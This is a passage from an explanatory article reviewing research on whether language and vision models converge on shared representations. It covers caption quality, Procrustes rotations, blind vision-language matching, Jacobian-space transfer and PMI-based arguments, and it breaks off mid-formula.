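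Herbst and colleagues suspected that the captions affected the results. Using several kinds of caption, they correlated the MMLU scores of 21 language models with how closely each model agreed with DINOv3. The approximate 95 percent intervals in the last column below come from a standard formula, not from the paper.

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|
| DOCCI: long, written by people | 0.66 | 0.32 to 0.85 |
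| DOCCI: cut to a tenth of the length | 0.59 | 0.21 to 0.81 |
| Wikipedia: short and noisy | 0.46 | 0.04 to 0.74 |
| CC3M: short, generated by a model | 0.26 | −0.19 to 0.62 |

On these same DOCCI captions, agreement also correlated with ARC scores (0.73) but not significantly with GSM8K scores. The trend held when the captions were summarized to a tenth of their length, so Herbst and colleagues conclude that it requires clean and informative captions, not necessarily long ones. However, Qwen3-8B wrote the summaries from the full descriptions and kept the most important content, so they aren't typical short captions.

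The ordering of the captions is suggestive, but the intervals overlap widely. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than the intervals imply because it uses the same 21 models throughout, but many of those models belong to the same families, which reduces its reliability.

The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions. Herbst and colleagues calculated one correlation across old and new models, from BLOOMZ to Qwen3. If agreement rose steeply among the weak models and then levelled off, that correlation would still be clearly positive, so their result doesn't establish that the newest models are still gaining. Koepke and colleagues ran their trend test on the original Wikipedia captions, which reduced agreement even between language models. If those captions limit the score, stronger language models' scores would stop rising at that limit whether or not their representations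 were still converging with those of vision models. Repeating the trend test with DOCCI captions, and reporting the newer models separately, would help settle the question.

GSM8K scores accounted for about a third of the variation in agreement among the 19 older models, but the trend from those models fits newer models worst on GSM8K. This may be because newer models' GSM8K scores depend more on training in mathematics, which doesn't help a model learn what a beach looks like.

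The trend also depends on the number of neighbours counted. When Koepke and colleagues used the gallery of a million Wikipedia pairs, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 on the ten nearest neighbours, but they still did on the nearest 1 percent. So where better language models agree more, the evidence concerns broad neighbourhoods.

### Some photographs produce much more agreement than others

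A single score for 1,024 pairs also hides large differences between photographs. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, looked for these differences without using the captions. They took four vision models (MAE, DINOv2, CLIP and a fine-tuned CLIP) and rotated each model's arrangement of the Wikipedia photographs to fit a common average arrangement as closely as possible. Rotation leaves the distances within each model unchanged. For photograph $j$ and model $i$, they then measured the remaining distance

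$$r_{ij} = \|(N_i T_i)_j - (N_{\text{joint}})_j\|$$

where $N_i$ contains the model's vectors, $T_i$ is the rotation and $N_{\text{joint}}$ is the average arrangement. A photograph has low dispersion if this distance is small on average, meaning that the four vision models place it in nearly the same position.

Vision and language models agreed much more closely on photographs with low dispersion than on randomly chosen photographs or those with high dispersion. Their agreement, measured by CKNNA (the version of CKA restricted to neighbours), was up to twice as high. When Hosseini and colleagues removed the quarter of the photographs with the highest dispersion, agreement rose for every pair of models, and it fell when they removed the quarter with the lowest.

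It is unclear what the low-dispersion photographs have in common, but the captions may be part of the answer. A picture of one plain object gives vision models little to disagree about and the caption writer little choice about what to mention. A crowded street scene allows more disagreement between models and more choice for the caption writer.

CLIP's training may also contribute, because two of the four vision models are versions of CLIP, so the average arrangement leans towards features that people put into captions. Hosseini and colleagues tested whether the dispersion among three models predicts how far the fourth lies from their average. The correlation was 0.43 for CLIP, whose fine-tuned version was still among the other three, but only 0.21 for DINOv2. This accounts for about 4 percent of the variation, so most of what makes a photograph unusual for DINOv2 is not shared with the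 other models.

When vision models disagree with one another about a photograph, a language model's failure to match one of them is weak evidence of an error. Anyone using a vision model in place of an answer key can easily filter out such photographs. However, those that remain are probably the easy ones, and they are less likely to include the concepts for which a check would be most useful.

### Telling a text-only model to see

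The score can also change when the caption stays the same. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave text-only models a "sensory prompt", an instruction to "see" or "hear". They found that a prompt to "see" reliably brings a language model's representations closer to those of a vision model, and a prompt to "hear" brings them closer to those of an audio model. Their explanation is that the prompt makes the model predict the next word as if it had visual or auditory evidence, which it never receives. Isola and Cheung also worked on the 2024 study.

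Instructing the model to see adds no information about the particular photograph, so it doesn't raise the information cap. The gain must come from how the language model uses the words it already has. This suggests that ordinary scores understate how much visual structure a text-only model has learned, because averaging over a bare caption doesn't reveal all of it. It is also further evidence that a low score isn't entirely due to the caption.

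The wording of the prompt becomes another choice that affects the result, along with the layer and the type of caption. If a researcher tries many prompts and reports the best score, part of the increase will come from selection, as it does in the search over layers. The shuffled comparison would then have to repeat the search over prompts too.

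## Mapping one model's space onto the other's

Most of the scores so far compare two tables of similarities. A stricter test uses some items with a known pairing to find a rule that converts one model's vectors into the other's, then applies the rule to new items. If the rule converts the vision model's vector for otters into one close to the language model's vector for "otter", even though otters weren't used to find the rule, then the two models must place otters in similar positions relative to the other items.

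Researchers usually restrict the rule to a rotation. If the columns of $A$ are the vision model's vectors and the columns of $B$ are the language model's vectors for the same items, the Procrustes method finds

$$\Omega = \arg\min_{R} \|RA - B\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^\top R = I$$

Under this condition, $R$ can rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it, so it preserves every distance and angle within the vision model's space. The exact solution is $\Omega = UV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition $BA^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$.

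A perfect rotation exists only if every pair of items has the same inner product in both models, so the test covers the whole layout, including distant pairs. If the map of Europe were cut along its borders and the pieces rearranged, the neighbour score would stay close to 1, but a rotation fitted on half the towns would put most of the others in the wrong place.

Testing on new items matters because a rotation in many dimensions is very flexible. In 1,280 dimensions, the embedding size of the largest MAE model, a rotation has 818,560 adjustable angles. That is enough to fit a lot of accidental structure in a few thousand items, but this structure doesn't carry over to items outside the fitting set.

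Even a mapping that works on new items shows only that the two models share relations, not that those relations are true. Two world maps in the Mercator projection can match exactly while both make Greenland look about as large as Africa, and finding that error requires measuring the land itself.

### Words and pictures instead of captions

Li and colleagues ran this test on 14 language models from four families (BERT, GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2) and 14 vision models from three (ResNet, SegFormer and MAE). ResNet was trained to classify photographs, SegFormer was trained both to do that and to label the regions of a scene, and MAE was trained without labels.

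For each concept, the study averaged the text-only model's vectors for the word over Wikipedia sentences that contain it, and averaged the vision model's vectors over at least 100 pictures of the concept. Nobody wrote the sentences to describe the pictures, so a caption writer's choices can't explain the agreement between the models. People still decided which pictures belong to which word, because the concepts are classes in ImageNet-21K.

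The main set had 5,942 concepts, none of them among the 1,000 classes used to train the vision models. Li and colleagues fitted a rotation on 70 percent of the concepts. They then rotated the picture vector of each remaining concept into the language model's space and ranked 79,059 English words and phrases by how close each was to the rotated vector. They repeated this for five random splits.

The best pair was the largest ResNet with the 30-billion-parameter OPT. The right name was among the nearest 100 words for 64.1 percent of the held-out concepts, and was the very nearest for about one in twenty. Random retrieval would put the right name among the nearest 100 only 0.15 percent of the time. Two stronger baselines also stayed below 1 percent:

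- Mapping the pictures to just the length and frequency of each word gave 0.61 percent. This tests whether the models only share the fact that common words name commonly photographed things.
- Fitting a rotation between OPT's vectors and a shuffled copy of them gave 0.11 percent. This tests whether the flexibility of the rotation can produce matches by itself.

One hundred words is about 0.13 percent of the 79,059-word list, which is narrower than the nearest 1 percent of photographs on which text and vision models agree steadily. But each item here is an average over many pictures, and averaging removes most of the detail on which the models differ. Li and colleagues describe the nearest ten words as roughly synonyms and grammatical forms, and the nearest 100 as a coarse semantic class. Even "coarse semantic class" is a bit generous, because the nearest words to one set of palm tree pictures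 included not only "royal palm" and "coconut palm" but also "palazzo" and "palatinate", which resemble "palm" mainly in spelling.

ResNet's training on class labels may have helped it. The published breakdown of results implies a score of about 56 percent for the largest MAE model with the same OPT model, so most of the success doesn't depend on labels. Scores rose with language model size in every family, with no sign of levelling off up to 30 billion parameters, but rose little with vision model size.

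### Which concepts the rotation misplaces

The rotation worked much better for some concepts than for others. The table shows how often the right name was among the nearest 100 words for the largest ResNet and OPT. Dispersion is the average distance between the vectors that one model gives to different examples of the same concept.

| Property of the concept | Easiest third or group | Middle | Hardest third or group |
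|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion of its pictures (low to high) | 70.5% | 63.4% | 58.4% |
| Dispersion of the word across sentences (low to high) | 67.6% | 65.1% | 43.7% |
| Number of meanings (one, two or three, four or more) | 57.2% | 39.6% | 25.4% |
| Word frequency (rank beyond 100,000, 10,000 to 100,000, top 10,000) | 64.0% | 56.1% | 24.7% |

Words with several meanings are harder to match to pictures. If a language model's vector for "crane" is an average over sentences about birds and sentences about building sites, it lies between the two, and neither kind of picture matches it well. Common words tend to have more meanings, which may explain why they did worst, but Li and colleagues did not separate the effect of frequency from that of multiple meanings. The figure for the most common words is also based on fewer than 100 pairs per split.

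This is a problem for using a vision model as an answer key, because "dog" and "kitchen" are common words. A miss on such a word may only mean that the averaging mixed several senses, not that the language model represents the animal or the room incorrectly.

Li and colleagues also fitted a rotation on 1,337 nouns and applied it to adjectives and verbs. With the largest ResNet, the right word was among the nearest 100 for 57.3 percent of the adjectives and 61.2 percent of the verbs. Chance was about 6 percent, because this list had only 1,690 words. The nearest word was right at most 3.2 percent of the time for any vision model, so the rotation could roughly locate a verb but almost never identify it.

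### How closely the rotated vectors match

Retrieval shows whether the right word is nearby, but not how well the vectors match. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the match for 25 vision models and 19 language models in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They reduced each model's vectors to the same number of dimensions, rescaled them so that every direction varied equally, and fitted one rotation per pair of models on a separate set of items.

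They then compared displacements, the steps from one item to another. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two models' vectors for item $i$ after the rotation, the score is

$$\cos(a_i - a_j,\; b_i - b_j)$$

A score of 1 means the step from "cat" to "dog" points the same way in both models, and 0 means the two steps are at right angles. Shang and colleagues also computed the cosine between the positions, $\cos(a_i, b_i)$. They used averages over ImageNet classes for concepts, and photographs and captions from Flickr30k for single items.

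| Models compared | Steps between concepts | Steps between single items | Positions of concepts | Positions of single items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and language | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Two vision models | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Two language models | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Untrained networks scored near zero on displacements, so the agreement comes from learning. On single items, a large DINO model, which trains without captions, reached 0.306 with Llama 3, and a large CLIP model reached 0.311, so the agreement doesn't depend on CLIP's training with captions.

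Shang and colleagues conclude that models share the directions between items more than the items' locations. The difference may be less interesting than it sounds. They put each model's average vector back before comparing positions, but subtracting one item from another removes that average. If both sets of vectors have an average of zero and the items are a random pair, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(a_i - a_j)\cdot(b_i - b_j)] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[a_i \cdot b_i]$$

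The squared lengths double as well, so the cosine for steps should roughly equal the cosine for positions. The average vectors therefore probably account for much of the gap in the table, and the displacement score mainly measures how well the rotation fits new items.

A cosine of 0.49 corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees, compared with about 90 degrees for unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space. The two models' steps between concepts clearly have something in common, but a language model's step from "wolf" to "dog" could differ a lot from the vision model's without being unusual.

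### Matching without any known pairs

A rotation fitted on known pairs relies on people to supply those pairs. Bender and Koller imagined a system that had a large amount of text and a large collection of photographs but nothing connecting the two. They argued that it could not answer a question like how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Li and colleagues reply that this argument fails if a language model and a vision model can be connected with little or no supervision. They got results well above chance with as few as 297 known pairs, but every algorithm they tried without any pairs failed.

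The two spaces might still contain enough information to match them. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, propose that a concept's relations to other concepts can identify it. Suppose a vision model has three unnamed clusters of pictures, two close together and one far away, and a language model places "cat" near "dog" and "airplane" far from both. The distant cluster is then probably the airplanes. If cats and dogs are equally far from airplanes, these distances don't determine which of the other two clusters is which, but adding "wolf" and "mouse" could.

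Roads and Love tested this by sampling thousands of ways to pair a set of word vectors with a set of image vectors. For each pairing, they correlated the similarities in the two sets, as RSA does, and checked whether pairings with more correct matches had higher correlations. The relation was weak with 10 concepts (0.16) but almost perfect with 300 (0.98). Some wrong pairings still had a higher correlation than the right one, especially in small sets.

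Errors within a category were much harder to detect. Swapping two concepts from the same category, such as "pear" and "apple", lowered the correlation by only 0.16 percent on average, compared with 1.31 percent for concepts from different categories, such as "pear" and "violin".

This is weaker evidence about vision models than it appears, because most of the image vectors came from people's annotations of photographs rather than from pixels, and the same algorithm, GloVe, produced both the image vectors and the word vectors. Sampling pairings shows only that better ones tend to score higher, not how to find the right one among the $300!$ possibilities.

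Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, did search for it, using actual vision models. If $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' tables of similarities, the task is to find the reordering $\pi$ of the words that minimises the total mismatch:

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \ell\big(X_{ij},\, Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\big)$$

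Here $\ell$ measures how much two entries differ. The search uses only the tables, and the true pairing is used only to score the result.

There are about 3.6 million ways to match ten classes, few enough to check them all. Schnaus and colleagues matched classes in CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, two collections of small photographs with the same ten classes. Using DINOv2 and text models trained to represent whole sentences, they got up to 80 percent of the classes right on CIFAR-10 and 100 percent on CINIC-10, compared with 10 percent by chance.

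A score of 80 percent requires the models to agree on relations within broad categories, as well as on the categories themselves. Six of the ten classes are animals and four are vehicles. If the models shared only that division, the matches within each group would be random. Random matching gets one item per group right on average, whatever the group's size, so the expected score would be two out of ten, or 20 percent.

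Schnaus and colleagues then removed the class labels from the pictures too. They used an algorithm to sort the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten clusters and matched the clusters with the ten class names. When DINOv2 was the vision model, 51.1 percent of the photographs got the right name with one text model and 37.3 percent with another.

The results for larger sets, from ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100, require more caution because Schnaus and colleagues used the true pairing to select the classes on which the two models agreed best. They then tested whether the search could recover that pairing on its own. Accuracy was often high for sets of fewer than 40 such classes and fell as the sets grew. On CIFAR-100, it fell faster for DINOv2 than for CLIP or a classifier trained on labels. Some sets of a few dozen concepts can therefore be matched blindly, but the results don't show that a researcher could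 pick such a set without already knowing the pairing.

It is unclear whether the method can scale. The computing time grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, so doubling the number of classes makes the search take about 32 times as long. The solver could prove that it had found the best order only for sets of up to 40 classes, and approximate answers are of little use. In one test with ten classes, the best order matched every class correctly, but two faster approximate methods got only 34 and 38 percent of the matches right. This may also be why Li and colleagues' attempts failed.

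Roads and Love's results suggest that matching gets easier with more concepts, while in Schnaus and colleagues' experiments it got harder. These findings can both be true because a larger set gives each concept more relations that could identify it, but also contains more very similar concepts, like "pear" and "apple", and vastly more wrong ways to match the two sets.

### Moving a word's vector into another model

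The tests above compare the vectors that models compute for their inputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) instead compares vectors that describe how a change inside a model would affect its output.

A language model scores each possible next word by comparing its final vector with a readout vector for that word. Let $u_t$ be the readout vector for word $t$, and let $J_\ell$ be a table (a Jacobian) that gives the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final vector. Then

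$$v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$$

is the direction in which a small push at layer $\ell$ raises the score of word $t$ the most. Murphy and Brostow call the set of these vectors for all words the model's J-space. Computing it for a language model requires only some ordinary text, with no captions or photographs.

A rotation works well between language models. Murphy and Brostow fitted one on 6,000 words and used it to move the vectors of 300 other words from one model to another. They compared the moved vectors' side effects on other words with those of the receiving model's own vectors. For example, a push towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". The two sets of side effects had a correlation of 0.78 at the middle layers, compared with 0.85 for the best linear map, which can also stretch the space.

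The more striking experiment used Qwen3-VL, an Alibaba model that answers questions about images. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on 1,446 words, which did not include the objects used in the test. They subtracted a language model's vector for "dog" from its vector for "elephant" and rotated the difference into Qwen3-VL's J-space for image patches. They then added the rotated vector only to the patches in one half of an image showing two dogs side by side. When asked what was in each half, Qwen3-VL reported an elephant in the changed half and a dog in the other.

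Across 24 such pairs of objects and four source models, Qwen3-VL named the new object only in the changed half in 92 percent of tests. Putting a real photograph of the new object there gave 90 percent, and a rotation fitted on shuffled words gave 0 percent. One of the source models, Gemma-3-12B, had also been trained on images, but the effect doesn't depend on it. On whole images, the three text-only models reached 91 percent, compared with 87 percent for all four.

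The vector's effect seems to depend partly on the picture. On a plain grey image, with no dog to replace, it still made Qwen3-VL name the new object 26 percent of the time. When Qwen3-VL answered questions about attributes, such as whether the object has wheels or can fly, 74 percent of its answers fitted the new object, compared with 6 percent without the vector.

### Does the second model's training on text matter?

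Whether the vision model learned from text matters a great deal if the experiment is supposed to show that text and vision lead to the same structure independently. Qwen3-VL learned from images paired with text, so, like CLIP, it is not a vision-only model. Its J-space for images also starts from words. Murphy and Brostow took the readout vectors that its language decoder uses to choose an answer and traced back which changes to the image patches would make each answer more likely.

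The rotation may therefore mostly match one language model's arrangement of words to another's. Qwen3-VL's own training would then link the word "elephant" to the image. On this reading, the text-only model contributes the relation between elephants and dogs, but need not have learned anything about what either looks like.

Two of Murphy and Brostow's comparisons support this reading. For each word, they averaged Qwen3-VL's image vectors over pictures whose captions mention it, without using the decoder's readouts. Before any rotation, the similarities among these averages correlated at only 0.07 with those in the language models, below the 0.12 that shuffling the words can produce. The J-space vectors reached 0.33. They also rotated GloVe vectors, which come from counts of how often words occur near one another, into Qwen3-VL. The rotated vectors changed the reported object in 51 percent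 of the tests on whole images, so a good part of the effect doesn't require a language model.

Murphy and Brostow accept that training on paired text is a confound, so they turned to 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. These had learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 numbered classes. A rotation fitted on nearly 600 class names let a language model's vectors raise the scores of 120 other classes. This transfer worked in both directions for all 437 pairs of models.

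The effect was much weaker than in Qwen3-VL. The rotated vectors had 23 percent of the effect of the classifier's own vectors, and 20 percent in the other direction. About two-thirds of the increase went to closely related classes. The intended class rose more than all its close relatives in 47 percent of the tests, compared with 29 percent by chance, so the models again agree better on the category than on the item. These classifiers were trained without text, but people had used words to decide which photographs belong together.

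Murphy and Brostow also used the classifiers to check the effect of sensory prompts. They asked four language models to imagine seeing an object or just to describe it, and compared the resulting vectors with the classifiers' vectors. The instruction to imagine made no clear difference, unlike the prompts to "see" in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Murphy and Brostow's comparison used class names instead of captions, which may explain why the results differed.

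The J-space result disappears in vision-only models, which are the most relevant case. DINOv2 and DINOv3 have no output for class names, so Murphy and Brostow trained a simple classifier on top of 14 of these models. The resulting J-spaces had a neighbour score of 0.140 with the language models, lower than the 0.174 for the same networks with random weights. The DINO models' image vectors still agreed with the language models, with a score of 0.215. The added classifier may be a poor way to find out how a DINO model would use what it has learned. But so far, all the models that respond to a language model's rotated vectors were trained with text or class labels.

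## What could cause the agreement: the world, shared data or human selection

Even vision models trained without captions, such as DINOv2, agree with text-only models far more often than chance. Huh and colleagues explain this with a mathematical argument in which the agreement comes entirely from the world. The argument assumes an idealised world, and where its assumptions fail, shared data and human choices can also affect the agreement.

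### How one world could produce two matching models

Huh and colleagues treat the world as a sequence of discrete events. A camera records each event as an image, a writer records it in words, and each model receives only one of these kinds of record.

Some events tend to happen close together. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that two moments picked from the same short stretch of time contain events $a$ and $b$, and let $P(a)$ be the probability of $a$ at any single moment. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two events is

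$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

PMI is positive if the events occur together more often than they would by chance, negative if they do so less often, and zero if they are independent.

The argument is about contrastive learners, networks that learn by telling real pairs of observations from random ones. A real pair comes from two nearby moments, and a random pair consists of two observations drawn independently. If a share $p$ of the training pairs is real, the true odds that a given pair is real are

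$$\frac{p\,P(a,b)}{(1-p)\,P(a)\,P(b)}$$

The logarithm of these odds is $\text{PMI}(a,b)$ plus the constant $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the network estimates the log odds as the inner product of its vectors for the two observations, the inner products approach this sum with enough data and training. Things that often occur together therefore get vectors pointing in similar directions.

The last step connects the two modalities. If each event always produces the same image, and no other event produces that image, then images occur together exactly as often as the events behind them. The same is true of words under the same condition. Therefore

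$$\langle f_{\text{img}}(a), f_{\text{img}}(b)\rangle - c_{\text{img}} = \text{PMI}(a,b) = \langle f_{\text{txt}}(a), f_{\text{txt}}(b)\rangle - c_{\text{txt}}$$

The two networks end up with the same table of similarities, up to a constant, without any captions to connect them.

### A world with four events

Suppose the world contains only four events, each taking up a quarter of all moments: a marsh ($a$), a crane that is a bird ($b$), a crane that lifts loads ($c$) and a scaffold ($d$). The joint probability is 0.10 for each event with itself and for the pairs $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$ in either order. It is 0.025 for every other combination. Independent events would give $0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$ each time, so

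$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{0.10}{0.0625} = \log 1.6 \approx 0.47$$

$$\text{PMI}(a,c) = \log\frac{0.025}{0.0625} = \log 0.4 \approx -0.92$$

One number per event is enough to represent this world exactly. If $a$ and $b$ have the value 0.83 and $c$ and $d$ have the value −0.83, the product of two events' values is 0.69 when they have the same sign and −0.69 when they have opposite signs. Each product equals the pair's PMI plus 0.22. An image model and a text model would both arrive at these values or the same values with the signs reversed. They would also both put the marsh and the bird at the same point, because the two occur equally often with everything else.

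Now suppose the text uses one word, "crane", for both $b$ and $c$, so the word applies to half of all moments. Its joint probability with the marsh is $0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125$, the same as if the two were independent ($0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$). The PMI is $\log 1 = 0$, so the text no longer contains the relation between marsh and bird. The same happens with "crane" and the scaffold. The image model still places the bird with the marsh, but the text model cannot, however much text about this world it receives.

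### What the derivation assumes

For the two tables to match, all of the following have to be true:

- Events are discrete, and each observation corresponds to exactly one event.
- Both networks learn contrastively, and "close together" means the same for images as for words.
- Both networks reach the best solution, and inner products can express the PMI table.
- The images and the texts record the same distribution of events.

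Most of the models in these comparisons, including the language models, MAE and DINOv2, don't learn contrastively. Huh and colleagues point to theoretical and empirical work suggesting that practical predictive learners also learn which things occur together. But Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, find it unclear how the PMI table relates to language models and general image models. They add that even CLIP doesn't quite fit, because its training also adjusts a scaling factor, which changes the best solution.

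Another problem is that "close together" means different things in photographs and text. Two things are close in a photograph if they fit in one frame, and close in a text if a writer mentions them within a few sentences, which may cover years of someone's life. The two kinds of closeness may not give similar tables, and Bangachev and colleagues object that PMI may differ between datasets as well as between modalities.

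They also question whether inner products can express the table. The vectors in actual models have a few thousand entries, while the table would cover billions of data points. Vectors that short can reproduce the table only if it has a very simple structure, and they know of no evidence that it does. Huh and colleagues prove that an exact representation exists under a severe smoothness condition. No two different events may occur together more often than chance, and all such pairs must have nearly equal PMI. The four-event world breaks this condition, since $\text{PMI}(a,b)$ is positive, yet one number per event represents it perfectly. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and Huh and colleagues expect that convergence doesn't require an exact representation.

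### The distribution of recorded events

The most important assumption for the use of agreement as a substitute for ground truth is the last one on the list. A network trained on photographs can learn only how often things occur together in photographs. If $s(a,b)$ is the chance that somebody records an occurrence of $a$ with $b$, the recorded distribution is

$$P_{\text{rec}}(a,b) \propto s(a,b)\,P(a,b)$$

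and the derivation leads to the PMI of $P_{\text{rec}}$, not of $P$.

Suppose people in the four-event world find a building crane beside a marsh striking, and record it four times as readily as anything else. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, the recorded PMI of marsh and building crane is about $\log 1.09$, up from $\log 0.4$. The two occur together less often than chance in the world, but slightly more often than chance in the records. If photographers and writers share this taste, the image model and the text model will agree perfectly, and both will be wrong about how marshes and building cranes are associated in the world.

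Huh and colleagues partly allow for the possibility that shared data causes the agreement. They write that an "event" may be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. Their derivation then applies to any body of records, but the shared representation is a model of those records and can't serve as ground truth about the world. They also predict that with scale "the model's biases will more accurately reflect the data's biases". They hope that larger models will make fewer false statements, provided the training data are a sufficiently complete and diverse set of measurements.

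A text-only model and a vision model could agree because the training data included text derived from pictures, because people made the same choices when they took photographs and when they wrote, or because text and images separately recorded regularities of the world. The comparison was meant to detect only the last of these causes.

### Text that came from pictures

The diagram that introduces the Platonic hypothesis includes an arrow from the image to the text, because a description can be based on a photograph instead of the event itself. The web contains a lot of such text, including alt text, which describes images for people who can't see them, and captions on news sites and in encyclopedias. In alt text, "dog" and "sofa" occur together because a dog and a sofa were in the same picture. A language model trained on enough alt text learns how often things occur together in photographs.

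He and colleagues describe the training corpora of vision and language models as "massive but disjoint". They are disjoint in that one consists of pixels and the other of words. But a photograph and its caption usually sit on the same web page, and a crawl can put the photograph in the image corpus and the caption in the text corpus.

It is hard to keep a text network's training data separate from images, as a captioning system in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* illustrates. The system uses a single map, fitted on 30,000 captioned photographs, to connect a text network to DINOv2 and DINOv3, and none of its networks trains on image-caption pairs. However, the text network learned from texts paired with 100 million web images, so its training data was tied to pictures even though it never received them.

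The test items may also have been in the training data, because the 2024 study took its captions from Wikipedia, a common source of training text for language models. This is probably a smaller problem here than in an exam, where a memorised answer earns the mark directly. A language model trained on the caption "2004 Volvo S80" doesn't learn from it which other photographs the picture resembles, so having seen the caption helps only if the surrounding article describes what the picture shows.

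Words can also reach vision models without captions. Images crawled from the web include shop signs, book covers and screenshots, so some of them contain written words. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) argues that models trained only on images learn how words are related in meaning. It tests this by comparing the nearest neighbours of words within a vocabulary in these models with those in text and speech models. If that is right, a "vision-only" model may still have learned something from language.

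### Choosing what to photograph

Even if every caption were removed, people would still have chosen what to photograph and what to write about. Language also directly influences which pictures are chosen for curated image sets. ImageNet's makers took its classes from WordNet, a database of English words, and then looked for pictures to match the nouns. DINOv2's training images had to resemble curated sets such as ImageNet, so English nouns influenced which pictures it was trained on.

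Some evidence suggests that which images a model is trained on matters little. Shang and colleagues compared vision models with the same training objective and report that the choice of dataset had little effect on how well the steps between items matched. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small learned connection. One network was trained on ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and the other on a collection of places, but the combined network still performed well.

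These results make it unlikely that the quirks of one dataset produce the agreement. They are much weaker evidence against human selection, since both of Lenc and Vedaldi's collections contain photographs that people chose to take and keep. Shang and colleagues argue that the convergence can't be due to human labels, because their models had diverse training objectives. That seems right, but a person who decides to photograph a cake affects the data whether or not anyone labels the photograph.

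### How a season gets into text

The third explanation needs a mechanism by which regularities in the world enter word statistics. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) describes one in detail. It starts with word-embedding methods like word2vec and GloVe, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. These methods effectively keep the strongest patterns in a table close to the PMI table.

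Take the twelve months. In English Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, so January relates to February much as June relates to July. A table with this symmetry has a known set of basic patterns, which are waves around the year. If the association fades smoothly with distance, the slowest waves are the strongest, and the vector for month $m$ is approximately

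$$w_m \approx A\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right) + \text{smaller, faster waves}$$

The months of the year form a circle when plotted on their two main directions. The same reasoning gives an open curve for historical years and something like a map for the US states. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in both word embeddings and large language models, which suggests that pairwise statistics matter for models that don't learn contrastively.

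They then deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the table, which covered 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out May, which is also an ordinary verb), because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, while "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

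The season acts here as a hidden common cause. Suppose word $i$ is most frequent at time $t_i$ in the year, and its probability at time $t$ is

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

where $g$ is largest at zero and falls off on both sides. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,\big(1 + \tilde K(t_i - t_j)\big)$$

where $\tilde K$ depends only on the time between the two peaks. The PMI of any two seasonal words therefore depends only on how far apart in the year they peak.

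This algebra isn't specific to words. Snow, skis and bare trees also appear in photographs at certain times of year, so an image model could learn the same circle independently. It wouldn't need the same PMI values, because in this idealised case any association that fades smoothly around the year gives the same slow waves. This is a weaker requirement than the identical tables in Huh and colleagues' derivation. Karkada and colleagues did not test image models, so this is a plausible but untested account of how the world could make text and vision agree.

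Human habits can produce structure in the same way. "Cake", "candle" and "balloon" occur together because of birthday parties, but the common cause of such a pattern could equally be people's taste in what to record. These patterns would be robust for the same reason as the circle of months. If photographers and writers both favour dogs on sofas, deleting every sentence that mentions both dogs and sofas may not remove the association, because "cushion", "blanket" and "living room" still connect them.

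### Common words agree more

If models learn co-occurrence statistics from finite data, they should agree more about things that occur often. Bangachev and colleagues tested this with common English words. They sorted the words by frequency, moved a window of 500 words down the list, and computed for each window the ten-neighbour score between six language models and six text-embedding models.

Agreement was higher for more frequent words. It was close to a straight line in $f^{-1/2}$, where $f$ is a word's relative frequency:

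$$\text{agreement} \approx \alpha - \beta f^{-1/2}$$

This is the form expected from ordinary sampling error, which halves when the number of examples quadruples. The trend persisted among words that every model processes as a single token, and among nouns, verbs and adjectives separately.

All twelve models in this test learned from text, so the result doesn't necessarily carry over to text and vision. Li and colleagues' rotation between words and pictures did worst on the most common words. The frequency trend also doesn't separate the possible causes. With more examples of a word, two models trained on samples of the same web will converge on the web's statistics, whether or not these match the world's.

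In a second analysis, which includes image models, Bangachev and colleagues used the properties of 30 sets of representations to predict agreement for all 435 pairs on COCO photographs and captions. Agreement tended to be higher when both models in a pair had been trained on a lot of text, or both on a lot of images. They interpret this as less noise in both models. But two very large crawls probably also share more pages than two small ones, so shared data could produce the same result. Many of the properties are also correlated, so it is hard to attribute the agreement to any one of them.

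### Why independent errors matter

Two witnesses who tell the same story are more convincing than one, unless they talked beforehand. For two models, the point can be written as a short formula. Let $w$ be the true similarity of a pair of things, and suppose each model's similarity is $w$ plus an error, $e_{\text{img}}$ or $e_{\text{txt}}$, that is unrelated to $w$. Across many pairs,

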